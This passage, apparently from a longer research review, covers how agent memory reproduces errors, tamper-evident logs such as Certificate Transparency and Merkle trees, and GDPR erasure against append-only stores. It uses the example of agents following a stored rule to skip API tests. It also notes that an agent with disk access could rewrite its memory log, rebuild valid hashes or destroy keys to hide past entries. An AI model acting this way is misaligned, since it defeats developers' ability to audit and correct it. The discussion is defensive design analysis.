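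*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) cites these findings as a reason to store fewer raw records. It proposes storing short tips that state when they apply, so the agent has no whole run to copy. But stored tips can also reintroduce errors, in a different way.

### How a deleted rule comes back

In the project whose API tests need Redis, suppose an agent's memory contains the rule "The API tests are unreliable and can be skipped." Over the next month, agents follow it in ten tasks, and the software records each session. A developer then deletes the rule. The next time a model reads the ten records to extract lessons, it finds ten finished tasks in which nobody ran the API tests, and it may write "This project doesn't require the API tests."

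*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. Deleting a rule doesn't change the records agents made while following it, or any newer rules a model has already drawn from those records.

They split the chance that a faulty rule returns in this way into three factors:

q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the records a model draws on include one made with a faulty rule in the agent's context. If they do, α is the chance that the new rule is also faulty, and η is the chance that the system then stores that faulty rule. If these were 50%, 40% and 90%, a new faulty rule would enter memory this way in 18% of updates. A developer can reduce each factor separately. Excluding every record made under a faulty rule brings q to zero, and never storing a faulty rule brings η to zero.

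### Guidance for one task only

The paper's own design, Anti-Persistence, brings η to zero by storing no rules. The software keeps every record with its outcome. For each new task, the agent either reads similar records as they are or has a model first turn them into guidance, which can be a set of action patterns, a plan, or a list of warnings drawn from past failures. After the task, the software stores the new record and deletes any guidance.

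Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up task in a simulated kitchen, where the agent has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. In one old record, the agent tried to heat a tomato that it hadn't picked up. In another, it put a potato on the table before heating it. The model uses these records to write warnings to hold an object while heating it and to heat it before putting it down. The agent follows the warnings and succeeds, and the software then deletes them. If a similar task comes up later, a model has to write the warnings again, but it can fit them to that task.

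The agent chooses among the four options by looking at how each did on similar tasks:

score = average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar past tasks it considers, at most ten, and n is how many of them used the option in question. A success scores 1 and a failure 0, minus 0.05 if the option took an extra model call. The average gives more weight to tasks that are more similar or more recent. The second term favours options the agent has rarely tried.

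In the notation used earlier, M(t+1) still depends on o(t) because the new record contains what the agent did. If a temporary warning was wrong, the agent may act on it, and the next model to read the record may draw the same wrong conclusion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and guarantee only that no later session reads the old guidance directly.

### Where discarding helped

They tested the design on simulated housework (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). They gave each agent ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then tested it on separate tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

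| Model and benchmark | Records only | Rules only | Records and rules | Records with discarded guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
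| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

The discarding design beat records alone in all nine settings. It lost to stored records and rules only with Gemma on ScienceWorld, by 2.2 points, which is well within the variation between runs (the discarding design had a standard deviation of 6.3 points). Reflexion, an older method in which the agent keeps written reflections, scored slightly higher than the discarding design with Gemma on ALFWorld (98.0%).

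The benefit of keeping only raw records depends heavily on the model. Averaged over the three benchmarks, this approach beat storing both records and rules by 18.6 points with Llama, 12.5 with Qwen and only 0.6 with Gemma. Gemma was the strongest of the three without any memory, so stored rules may mainly hurt weaker models.

Writing fresh guidance didn't increase the average number of model calls. The agents made 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 with records alone, partly because they sometimes skipped the guidance and in some settings needed fewer steps to finish. These averages don't account for the length of each call.

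A separate comparison changed only what happened to the guidance after the task. With Llama on ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 54.7% of the time when the software discarded the guidance and 26.7% when the software stored it for later tasks. The gap was 12.3 points with Llama on WebShop, and 3.3 and 6.7 points with Qwen on the same two benchmarks. The researchers didn't report this comparison for Gemma.

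### Whether errors really reproduce

These results are good evidence for discarding guidance, at least with the two weaker models, but they don't show that error reproduction caused the difference. A stored rule can also do harm because it doesn't suit the next task, as with the puzzle note about frames.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether errors reproduce. They flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, a new rule was more likely to be flagged if it came from records made with a flagged rule in context. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, with Llama on ALFWorld.

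But a flagged rule isn't necessarily wrong. The software may retrieve it mostly for hard tasks, and a new rule drawn from records of those tasks will probably come up for hard tasks too. The paper also gives no group sizes for these rates, and the researchers haven't checked the totals against the detailed logs. They present the result as consistent with reproduction but make no claim about cause.

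In another test, Qwen attempted 30 tasks in simulated apps. It succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. The wrong rules did little damage here, and the experiment stopped before any model could draw new rules from the resulting records.

They also had GPT-5.5 vet each new rule before storage, which raised the score of a rules-only memory on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved rules to the discarding design as a fixed layer, that design's score fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The agent was reading the stored rules directly, so the loss can be explained without reproduction.

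An error can also return when nothing in memory causes it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested an agent on tasks for which it had retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed to be wrong, both with and without that lesson. Removing the lesson cut the rate of the specific error from 50% to 30%. The remaining errors may come from other retrieved entries or from the model itself, which can repeat a mistake because its weights haven't changed. Wang and colleagues didn't isolate the errors that a model reproduces from the raw record. Doing so would require planting a faulty rule, deleting it, and comparing the rules that a model writes from records made with and without it.

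### When the error is the only evidence

The effect of a wrong record depends on what else the store contains. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MemDoctor*, using an assistant that remembers long conversations with text and images. They changed one fact in its memory to a plausible wrong value, let the conversation continue, and then asked about that fact. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same record without changing any facts.

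Of 133 such distortions, 80% were still in memory at the end of the conversation. The assistant gave a wrong answer 45% of the time, compared with 2% in the control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record.

| Other evidence for the fact | Distortions | Wrong after the distortion | Wrong in the control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 71% | 3% | 68 points |
| In other records or images | 58 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

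This assistant merges its records, so a later merge may restore the right value. An append-only store would have kept every distortion. If it held the transcripts as well as the notes, it would also have kept the original statement, making a repair possible. In one of Jiang and colleagues' cases, a note recorded that placing a warehouse near an airport cuts delivery time "by a significant amount". Their repair system recovered the figure of 20–40% from the original conversation.

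The repair system checks every answer because it has no way to identify the wrong ones in advance. On the full benchmark it corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers and made 44 of 1,244 right ones wrong. Planted distortions were harder to detect. In two thirds of those cases the model found no error, because its memory supported the answer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that when every record contains the same error, detecting it probably requires a signal from outside the memory.

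A model can also overlook good evidence. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed an agent that rewrites its notes after every step. In one run, the notes listed an unknown substance in a metal pot, and the agent kept this claim through several updates in which it saw that the pot was empty. They chose this run because it showed the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. An append-only log would at least have kept each sighting of the empty pot for a later reader.

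The number of records that agree is a poor guide to whether they are right, because experience-following produces copies. If one record in ten is wrong, three independent records will all be wrong one time in a thousand, but if two of the records copy the third, all three will be wrong one time in ten. The ten sessions without API tests are copies of this kind, so together they count as at most one piece of evidence.

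Users' messages may not be independent of the assistant's earlier errors either. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) distinguishes errors that last because they stay in memory from those that last because they change the user's later questions. With one of its two models, errors about preferences lasted mainly through memory, while errors about plans and routines depended more on the later questions. A user who accepts a mistaken travel plan will ask about hotels in the wrong city, and the user's own words in the transcript then seem to confirm the plan.

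Better evidence comes from sources that the assistant's earlier output didn't influence, such as a test run with Redis switched on, a hotel booking, or an unprompted correction from the user. An append-only store prevents such evidence from being rewritten, but the software still has to retrieve it alongside the error.

The software can also keep track of which records are copies. For their audit, Wang and colleagues noted which stored rules were in the agent's context when it produced each record. A developer could do the same for every retrieved entry. If an entry turns out to be wrong, the software could stop retrieving the records that agents made after reading it, without deleting anything. That would also hide a lot of sound work, since an agent that wrongly skipped the API tests may have done everything else in the session correctly.

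## Certificate Transparency and secure logs as models for append-only memory

An append-only store protects old evidence only if nobody can bypass the append-only rule. A coding agent with disk access could edit the memory file directly, and so could an intruder who took over the machine. Security researchers have studied this problem for decades because experienced attackers often alter the logs first to hide a break-in. Secure logs let an outsider detect changes to old records without trusting the machine that holds them. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates.

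### Protecting what came before a break-in

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey describe a machine that keeps its own log and only occasionally contacts a trusted computer. (They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999.) One of their examples is an electronic wallet that occasionally connects to a bank. If an attacker takes control of the wallet at noon, the bank should still be able to tell whether the morning's entries are genuine.

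No method can protect log entries written after an attacker takes control of the machine, because the attacker can then make it write anything. Cryptography also can't prevent entries from being deleted, which requires write-once hardware such as a printer. If the machine always had a reliable connection to a trusted computer, it could send each entry there as it was written, and no more complex method would be needed.

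Schneier and Kelsey's method uses a secret key that changes with every entry. The two computers share the first key. For each entry, the logging machine computes an authentication code from the log so far and the current key. It then derives the next key with a one-way function and erases the old one. An attacker who arrives after 500 entries finds key 501 but can't work back to key 500, so they can't produce a valid code for a rewritten morning entry. The trusted computer can recompute every key from the first.

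### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

The method also links the entries with a cryptographic hash function, which turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length string (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, so a hash works as a fingerprint.

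In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

Y(j) = H(Y(j−1), entry j)

The latest value is therefore a fingerprint of the whole log. If somebody changes "The user is vegetarian" in the first entry to "The user eats meat", the first hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who saved the latest value before the change can recompute it from the altered log and see that the two values differ.

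A chain is slow to check because the proof for an old entry has to include something for every later one. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes. Their own design needed about 3 kilobytes. It is based on a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one hash, the root, is left. With eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, the tree looks like this:

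| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | h0, h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7 |
| Pairs | h01, h23, h45, h67 |
| Groups of four | h0123, h4567 |
| Root | h01234567 |

Here h01 is the hash of h0 and h1 together, h0123 is the hash of h01 and h23, and so on.

Suppose entry 5 is "Start Redis before running the API tests", and a developer who already has the root wants to know whether the log contains it. The log keeper sends the entry and three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The developer then computes:

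1. h5, from the text of the entry
2. h45 = H(h4, h5)
3. h4567 = H(h45, h67)
4. root = H(h0123, h4567)

If the result matches the root, the log contains exactly that text in that position. This is an inclusion proof. To fake one, the keeper would need a different text that leads to the same root, which nobody knows how to find. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes and a log of a billion about 30.

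### How Certificate Transparency uses the tree

When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate, which is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If an authority makes a mistake or somebody hacks it, a criminal could get a certificate for the bank's site, and browsers would accept it.

Certificate Transparency dates from 2013 (McPherrin, 2025, *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*). Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack a receipt. A bank, for example, can check new entries for certificates it never requested. The logs don't prevent bad certificates, but they let the people affected find out (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021, *Certificate Transparency Version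 2.0*). The Version 2.0 specification uses essentially the same tree as Crosby and Wallach's.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log that produced a given root. The root changes as the log grows, so a dishonest keeper could rewrite old entries and compute the next root from the altered log. Monitors therefore also ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the new log begins with the entire old log.

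Suppose a monitor saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The old root was H(h0123, h45). The keeper sends h0123, h45 and h67. The monitor combines the first two and checks the result against the old root, then computes H(h0123, H(h45, h67)) and checks that against the new one. If both match, entries 0 to 5 haven't changed. If the keeper had altered entry 2, the new tree would have a different h0123, and no single value of h0123 could produce both roots. Laurie and colleagues give a limit on the length of a consistency proof, which for a million entries is 21 hashes.

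A keeper could pass all these checks and still cheat by maintaining two logs. It could show browsers a log with the criminal's certificate and show the bank a log without it. Each log would have valid roots and a consistent history, so the readers could detect the problem only by comparing roots. If two roots for the same number of entries differ, the keeper has signed two contradictory statements. If the logs differ in length, the readers can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the keeper can't produce.

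Crosby and Wallach therefore require either that everyone who receives a signed root pass it on to auditors, or that the log's keeper publish its roots where all auditors see the same ones. Laurie and colleagues do not specify how to compare roots, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

### What a secure log reveals

| What somebody does | When an outsider can detect it |
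|---|---|
| Changes or removes an old entry | When they check the log against an earlier root that covers the entry |
| Cuts off the newest entries | Only if they have a root that covers those entries |
| Shows different logs to different readers | Only if the readers compare roots |
| Accepts an entry but never adds it | Only if they have a receipt for it |
| Adds a false entry | Only if they read it and know that it is false |

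An intruder would most want to delete the newest entries, since those describe the break-in. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, point out that Schneier and Kelsey's method can miss this while the log is still open. The first 400 entries of a 500-entry chain are themselves a valid chain, and the trusted computer has no expected count to check against because events come at irregular intervals.

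Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to combine each new signature into one running signature and erase the separate ones. An intruder who finds the running signature for 500 entries can't work out what it was after 400, but an old copy from that point, perhaps in a backup, would presumably still match a log cut back to 400 entries. A simpler remedy is for someone outside the system to save the root often, along with the number of entries it covers. If they save it every hour, an intruder can remove at most the last hour's entries without detection.

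These protections depend on someone auditing the log. Crosby and Wallach note that a keeper who knows nobody will audit a root can freely tamper with the entries it covers. Random checks can be enough against a keeper who tampers regularly. If auditors have a 5% chance of catching each instance, the chance that they miss all of 60 instances is 0.95^60, or about 5%. They would still miss a single instance 95% of the time.

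Detecting a loss doesn't restore the missing entries, so somebody needs to keep a second copy. This applies to honest logs too, because their operators can shut them down. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also runs logs, would stop adding to its older logs in November 2025 and shut them down three months later. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now describes only the replacements as operating.

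False entries can pass every check in a secure log, and this is the limit that matters most for AI memory. *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents* (Wright, 2025) proposes agents that answer only from entries whose hashes are on a blockchain, a public ledger with copies on many computers. The hashes support only the last part of Wright's claim that such agents "cannot hallucinate, cannot fabricate, and cannot revise history". If Khemani's ChatGPT profile went into such a log, the inclusion proof for his imaginary trip to Turkey would be as valid as the one for his real trip to Thailand. An agent could then reason correctly from the Turkey entry and still give a wrong answer.

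### SSGM: an unchangeable log behind an editable memory

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a framework called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), which gives an agent both an append-only log and a memory it can edit. The log holds the raw record of what happened. The agent reads from the editable memory, which is a graph of connected facts. From time to time, the software corrects the graph by comparing it with the log.

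In their example, a user likes mildly spicy food. One rewrite drops "mildly", a later one records that the user loves very spicy food, and the assistant then suggests wings with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chilli. The log still contains what the user said, so the software can restore the original preference.

Lam and colleagues argue that these corrections limit how far memory can drift from the truth. If each update adds an error of at most ε, T updates can add as much as T × ε. If the software corrects the graph every N updates, the error can reach no more than about N × ε, plus whatever the correction leaves behind. With ε = 0.01, 50 uncorrected updates could add 0.5, but correcting every ten updates would keep the total to about 0.1.

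The calculation assumes that the correction works, and this assumption most needs testing. Periodic rebuilding may well help, since notes written in one pass did better than continually updated ones in the puzzle experiment. But the log preserves the agent's mistakes, so a rebuild can bring back a faulty rule such as the one about skipping the API tests.

SSGM has not been shown to work in practice. Lam and colleagues present design principles without software or experimental results. They suggest three hypotheses for later studies: that the checks limit drift, that access rules reduce leaks between users, and that checking for contradictions slows down writing to memory.

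The design can also admit harmful entries, because it rejects a new entry only if it contradicts protected core facts. "The API tests are unreliable and can be skipped" would get in unless somebody had already protected a fact about the tests. Lam and colleagues also recognise that a strict check could reject a real change, such as a user's new address.

They also want each entry to carry cryptographic evidence that it came from a trusted source. This would stop a stranger from writing to the store directly, but it wouldn't help when a trusted assistant copies a claim from a hostile web page, because the assistant would be the source of the entry.

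Finally, the software leaves out entries that nobody has used for a while. It gives each entry a freshness score

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the last retrieval, and η and κ set how fast the score falls. With η = 30 days, κ = 1 and a minimum score of 0.5, an entry disappears from the agent's view after three weeks without use. Retrieving it resets the clock, as in Smallville. What the agent searches for can therefore affect what it reads later, even though the log behind the memory never changes.

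### Why a perfect log can still be a misleading memory

An auditor checks whether an entry is still in the log and unchanged. An entry can pass this check and still never reach the model, which receives only a handful of entries to use in deciding what to do.

Suppose a developer adds "Start Redis before running the API tests" in January. Over the next few months, agents add ten notes saying that the API tests failed and that it was fine to skip them for a small change. A new agent then searches for "skip API tests for a small change", and the software retrieves the five best matches. All five are likely to advise skipping the tests, because the ten notes outnumber the developer's entry, are newer, and are worded more like the query. The developer can still get a valid inclusion proof for the January entry, since it is unchanged.

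This happened to the driving agent in the previous section, which did worse when the software stored every new run than when it stored none. The old runs were the same in both cases, but the new ones could take their place in the prompt.

A bank is more likely to notice false certificates for its website if a criminal gets a thousand of them, while a model is more likely to read a false note if its memory contains a thousand copies, and it may treat the repetition as evidence that the note is true. Certificate logs also limit who can flood them, because they accept only certificates that trace back to an authority on the log's list. A memory to which an assistant can append anything has no such limit.

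Crosby and Wallach describe a technique that could help, because it lets a log keeper prove that a list of search results is complete. Suppose people have confirmed entries 2 and 5 in the eight-entry tree, and each has a flag that marks it as confirmed. The software also flags every hash above a flagged entry, and it includes the flags in what it hashes.

When someone asks for all confirmed entries, the keeper sends entries 2 and 5. For the rest of the tree, it sends h01, h3, h4 and h67, each labelled as having no flag. If the keeper labelled entry 2 as unflagged to hide it, the root would no longer match.

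Memory software could use this method to show that it had put every confirmed entry into the prompt, however many other notes the agent had written. Someone other than the agent would have to set the flags. The developer must also choose the labels when the log begins, so the method can't prove that a similarity search found the best matches for an arbitrary query. A model that received the confirmed entry about Redis could still follow the notes that contradict it.

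### Who has to be independent of whom

In Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities write the entries, log keepers store them, and monitors read them and compare roots. One organisation can have more than one of these roles. Let's Encrypt, for example, issues certificates and keeps logs. According to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a 2026 mailing-list post, Sectigo uses one of its own logs and one of Google's. The arrangement is still useful because outsiders can read the logs. Crosby and Wallach's design requires no trust in the log keeper, but it needs at least one honest auditor.

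Whether the assistant or a separate summarizer writes the assistant's memory, that writer must not control the log. An agent that could change the stored files and sign new roots could rebuild the whole log with valid hashes, and only an old root saved elsewhere would reveal the change. A hosted assistant normally can't do this, because it must send its requests to software that the company controls. An agent with command-line access on a user's laptop might be able to.

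For that agent, the simplest protection is to send every entry to a machine it can't reach. Schneier and Kelsey needed their method because their machine was often offline, but most assistants already need a connection to reach the model. A Merkle tree is worthwhile when readers don't trust whoever keeps the log, for example when a user or regulator wants evidence that a company hasn't altered its records.

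In that situation, the monitor has to be independent of the company. Users of ChatGPT's memory page, for example, don't see the text the model works from. A company could display a root for the memory it used in each conversation, and users could check it against the version on their screen. They would still have to trust the company's statement that the model received that version.

Any program can compare hashes, but spotting a false entry requires knowledge of its subject. A second copy of the assistant is a poor choice of checker because the text that misled the first copy may also mislead the second. Certificate Transparency works well here because a bank knows which certificates it requested. Similarly, a user knows whether they are vegetarian, and a developer can find out whether the tests need Redis. It's less clear who would notice a bad general lesson, such as the shopping agent's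 note to always go to the next page of results.

Whoever finds a false entry also needs a way to stop its use. In Certificate Transparency, they ask the issuing authority to revoke the certificate, which stays in the log. A memory system could mark the entry as withdrawn. But if the assistant can set those marks or control the ranking of the other entries, it can decide what it reads next without changing any entry in the log.

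## Erasure and correction rights against an append-only memory

Marking a false entry as withdrawn keeps its text available to an auditor, but the text may be about someone who wants it deleted. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have data about them corrected and, in many cases, erased. Corrections are often possible in a store that never deletes anything, but erasure is much harder.

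### Accuracy, correction and erasure

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes nearly everything an assistant remembers about its user. Its duties fall on whoever decides why and how to use the data, which for the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude is the company providing the service. People who keep notes about their own lives on their own laptops are generally exempt.

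Three provisions matter most for memory:

- Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody has complained.
- Article 16 lets a person demand the correction of inaccurate data. They can also have incomplete data completed, for example with a supplementary statement.
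- Article 17 lets a person demand erasure on any of several grounds. The company may no longer need the data, the person may have withdrawn the consent it relied on, or it may have used the data unlawfully. A person can also object to the use of the data, and the company must then erase them unless it has overriding legitimate grounds. There are exceptions for free expression, duties under EU or national law, archiving in the public interest, research and legal claims, among others.

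Suppose an assistant's memory lists a trip to Turkey that the user never took, as Khemani's ChatGPT profile did. An append-only store can add "Correction: the user did not go to Turkey." If the software always retrieves the correction along with the original, or in place of it, this may well satisfy Article 16. It doesn't satisfy Article 17, because the original is still there. If a user wants an assistant to forget that they have diabetes, adding "Don't mention the user's diabetes" can even make things worse, because it creates a second record of the diagnosis.

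Whether an entry is inaccurate depends on what it is meant to record. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice reasoned that a candidate's wrong answers are not inaccurate data, since they correctly record what the candidate wrote. By the same logic, if a user asks about Turkey but has never been there, a transcript of the question is accurate, while a note that the user went there is not. Raw records should therefore need fewer corrections than notes, but the right to erasure covers both.

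### Crossing out an entry

In the closest case to a "withdrawn" mark, a man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its baptismal register. The diocese crossed out his details but left them readable, and added a note that he had left the Church. The Belgian Data Protection Authority ordered the diocese to erase the details. In a similar dispute, Ireland's regulator had instead accepted a supplementary statement in the register, according to BvD's *Pursuing Religion Is a Fundamental Right, but So Is Data Protection*.

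The Court of Justice of the EU's *Hearing* (2026) explains that a Belgian court then asked the Court whether a note in the margin could satisfy the right to erasure. Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court, gave her opinion on 1 October 2026. She thinks national courts must weigh the person's rights against the Church's reasons for keeping the record. If the Church loses, crossing out the details is not enough. The Pillar's *EU bishops* (2026) quotes the Court's press release, which says the data must be "rendered illegible" to the extent needed to stop people identifying the man. The Church could still record that a baptism took place on that date, and might be able to keep the details for archiving or historical research.

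The opinion doesn't bind the court, though Europa Press' *La Abogada General de la UE considera que los ciudadanos tienen derecho* notes that the court usually follows such opinions. If it does here, a company whose memory system marks entries as withdrawn but keeps the text will have trouble claiming to have erased them. The mark stops the model from reading the entry, but the company can still read it. Marking entries this way better fits the right under Article 18, which lets a person in some situations ask a company to keep data but stop using them, for instance while the two sides dispute whether the data are accurate.

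The bishops' commission objects that a baptismal record without a name loses its meaning, and that the entry also contains data about parents, godparents and the priest. An entry in an assistant's memory can also contain data about several people. For example, "The user's sister Ana is allergic to nuts" is about both the user and Ana, who may disagree about whether to keep it. But an assistant's operator has less reason to refuse erasure than the diocese, whose register is a unique paper book with other people's details on the back of the pages, according to the Belgian court's questions published on EUR-Lex.

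### A delete command that keeps the original

chronomemory, a storage system for AI agents, shows what a crossed-out entry looks like in software. specsmith's *ESDB — WAL and Hash Chain* describes a log file in which every write becomes one line of text, linked to the previous line by a hash. Calling `delete()` adds a line that marks the record as deleted. The line with the original record stays, so anyone who can open the file can find it with an ordinary text search. This is deliberate. In the documentation's words, records "can be marked inactive but never physically removed."

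The software also saves a snapshot of the store's current state to a second file every 50 events. If a developer deletes a record just after a snapshot, the record stays in that file until the next snapshot, nearly 50 events later.

A developer can also run `compact()`, which cuts the log to a single line and puts the full state into the snapshot. This removes the original text from the log, although the documentation says no data is ever deleted from it. Whether this amounts to erasure depends on whether the new snapshot keeps deleted records, which specsmith doesn't specify. Using `compact()` to remove one person's entry also removes everyone else's history from the log.

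The delete command in chronomemory probably keeps too much data to satisfy Article 17, but compacting the log can remove entries that an auditor or investigator needs. Compaction starts a new hash chain, and the built-in check, `chain_valid()`, still reports that the chain is intact, so someone could hide an earlier entry by compacting the log and still pass the check. A marker in the compacted log shows that it was compacted, but not what the removed lines said.

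### The European guidelines on blockchain

The closest official guidance on unchangeable records comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. It published a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May found very few changes between the two.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) are not about AI, and part of them doesn't apply to a blockchain that a single organisation runs for itself, the kind most similar to an assistant's log. However, the EDPB says that such an organisation must still assess whether it needs a blockchain, and that the safeguards could be useful for any blockchain containing personal data.

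The EDPB's blockchain guidelines reject the argument that erasure is technically impossible. A company has to plan for erasure when it designs the system, and if it hasn't, complying may mean deleting the whole chain. A log's permanence doesn't justify keeping personal data forever, and a person's consent doesn't remove their rights. The EDPB recommends using something other than a blockchain if a company doesn't need the strong protection against tampering.

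The guidelines are more flexible about correction. Sometimes adding a later entry that cancels the earlier one is enough, even though the earlier one stays visible, but other cases require erasure. The EDPB doesn't list which cases require it, but a later entry might well be enough for a wrong delivery address and not for a false note about a criminal record.

In a response to the draft guidelines, Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that the guidelines overlook the immutability of blockchains and are out of touch with how they operate. The objection is reasonable for a public blockchain, where thousands of strangers may hold copies and nobody can make them all delete an entry. It is much weaker for an assistant's memory, because one company normally controls every copy. That company can delete an entry, but unless it designed the log with deletion in mind, it can then no longer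 prove that nobody else has tampered with the log.

### Keeping only a hash

One such design puts the text in an ordinary database and only its hash in the append-only log. To erase an entry, the company deletes the text. The log still passes every check because its contents have not changed.

A plain hash can give the text away, though. If a profile contains one of 10 diets and one of 40 time zones, there are 400 possible profiles. Anyone with the hash can compute all 400 hashes and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software adds a long random string, called a salt, to the text before hashing it, and keeps the salt outside the log. A salt of 32 random bytes has 2^256 possible values, far too many to try. When the company deletes the text, it deletes the salt too.

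The EDPB treats even a salted hash as personal data. It considers that deleting the salt should make the hash impossible to link to the original, provided nobody has leaked the salt or broken the hash function. It describes a similar method, the cryptographic commitment, in which a log entry commits the company to a text without revealing it. In the strongest version, the entry fits every possible text equally well, so no amount of computing power can recover the original after the company deletes it and the secret used to check it.

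### Destroying the key

The alternative is to keep the text in the log but encrypt each person's entries with a separate key. To erase someone's entries, the company destroys that person's key. If the log's hashes cover the encrypted text, they remain valid, so an auditor can still confirm that nobody has changed or removed an entry.

With one key per person, a company can erase everything about a user who closes their account by destroying that key. To erase a single memory, it needs a separate key for each entry. Storing these keys isn't a great burden, because a million typical 32-byte keys fit into 32 megabytes. Destroying every copy of a key may be harder, since companies back up their keys to avoid losing them.

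The EDPB accepts that deleting the key makes the encrypted text unintelligible, but only until somebody breaks the encryption, and only if nobody copied the key beforehand. It still counts the encrypted text as personal data and warns that a log kept forever will outlast even the best encryption. In its guidelines' section on people's rights, it advises against putting plain, encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain. If a company must put something there, the EDPB prefers a proof that the data exist, such as a keyed hash or a commitment, with the data themselves stored elsewhere.

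| Method | What stays in the log | How European regulators see it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the entry as deleted | The full text | Enough for some corrections, but not erasure according to the Belgian regulator |
| Keep a salted hash, and delete the text and salt | A hash that should no longer match anything | Better than storing the data in the log, but personal data as long as somebody can link it |
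| Encrypt the entry and destroy the key | The encrypted text | Unintelligible for now, but still personal data, and not advisable on a blockchain |

All three also leave dates, account numbers and the number of entries in place, unless the developer handles them separately. The EDPB notes that limits on how long a company may keep data also apply to these details.

Neither the hash nor the key fully solves the problem for an assistant's memory, because the model needs readable text. The software decrypts an entry, computes a vector for similarity search and inserts the text into a prompt. The assistant may then repeat the text in a reply that goes into a transcript. Destroying the key does not erase these copies.

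An assistant that can destroy an encryption key can make its own past entries unreadable without altering the log, so a developer who wants to keep evidence of what the assistant did also has to keep the keys out of its reach.

### What the 2026 amendments would change

The EU is revising the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed a negotiating position. Two law firms' summaries, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), list no changes to the rights of correction or erasure. As of late November, the European Parliament hadn't adopted a position, so negotiations on a final text couldn't begin.

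A proposed new Article 25a could still affect memory indirectly by clarifying when data without a name count as personal. According to Lewis Silkin, the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. An outside monitor that holds only salted hashes of a memory log might then fall outside the GDPR, but the company that holds the text and the salts would still be covered.

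The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports critics' view that a proposed legal basis for AI would presume that AI companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data. If they're right, a user might find it harder to get an assistant's memory erased by objecting to it, because the objection fails when the company's grounds override the user's. But the Council's version refers explicitly to the right to object, and Lewis Silkin describes the proposal more mildly, as a clarification.

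### Notes that outlast the chat they came from

Even where deletion works, it may leave copies elsewhere. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat "does not necessarily delete a separate saved memory created from that chat." Deleting the memory doesn't remove the fact from old conversations either. A user who wants something gone has to delete it from the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. If they turn memory off and later turn it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain.

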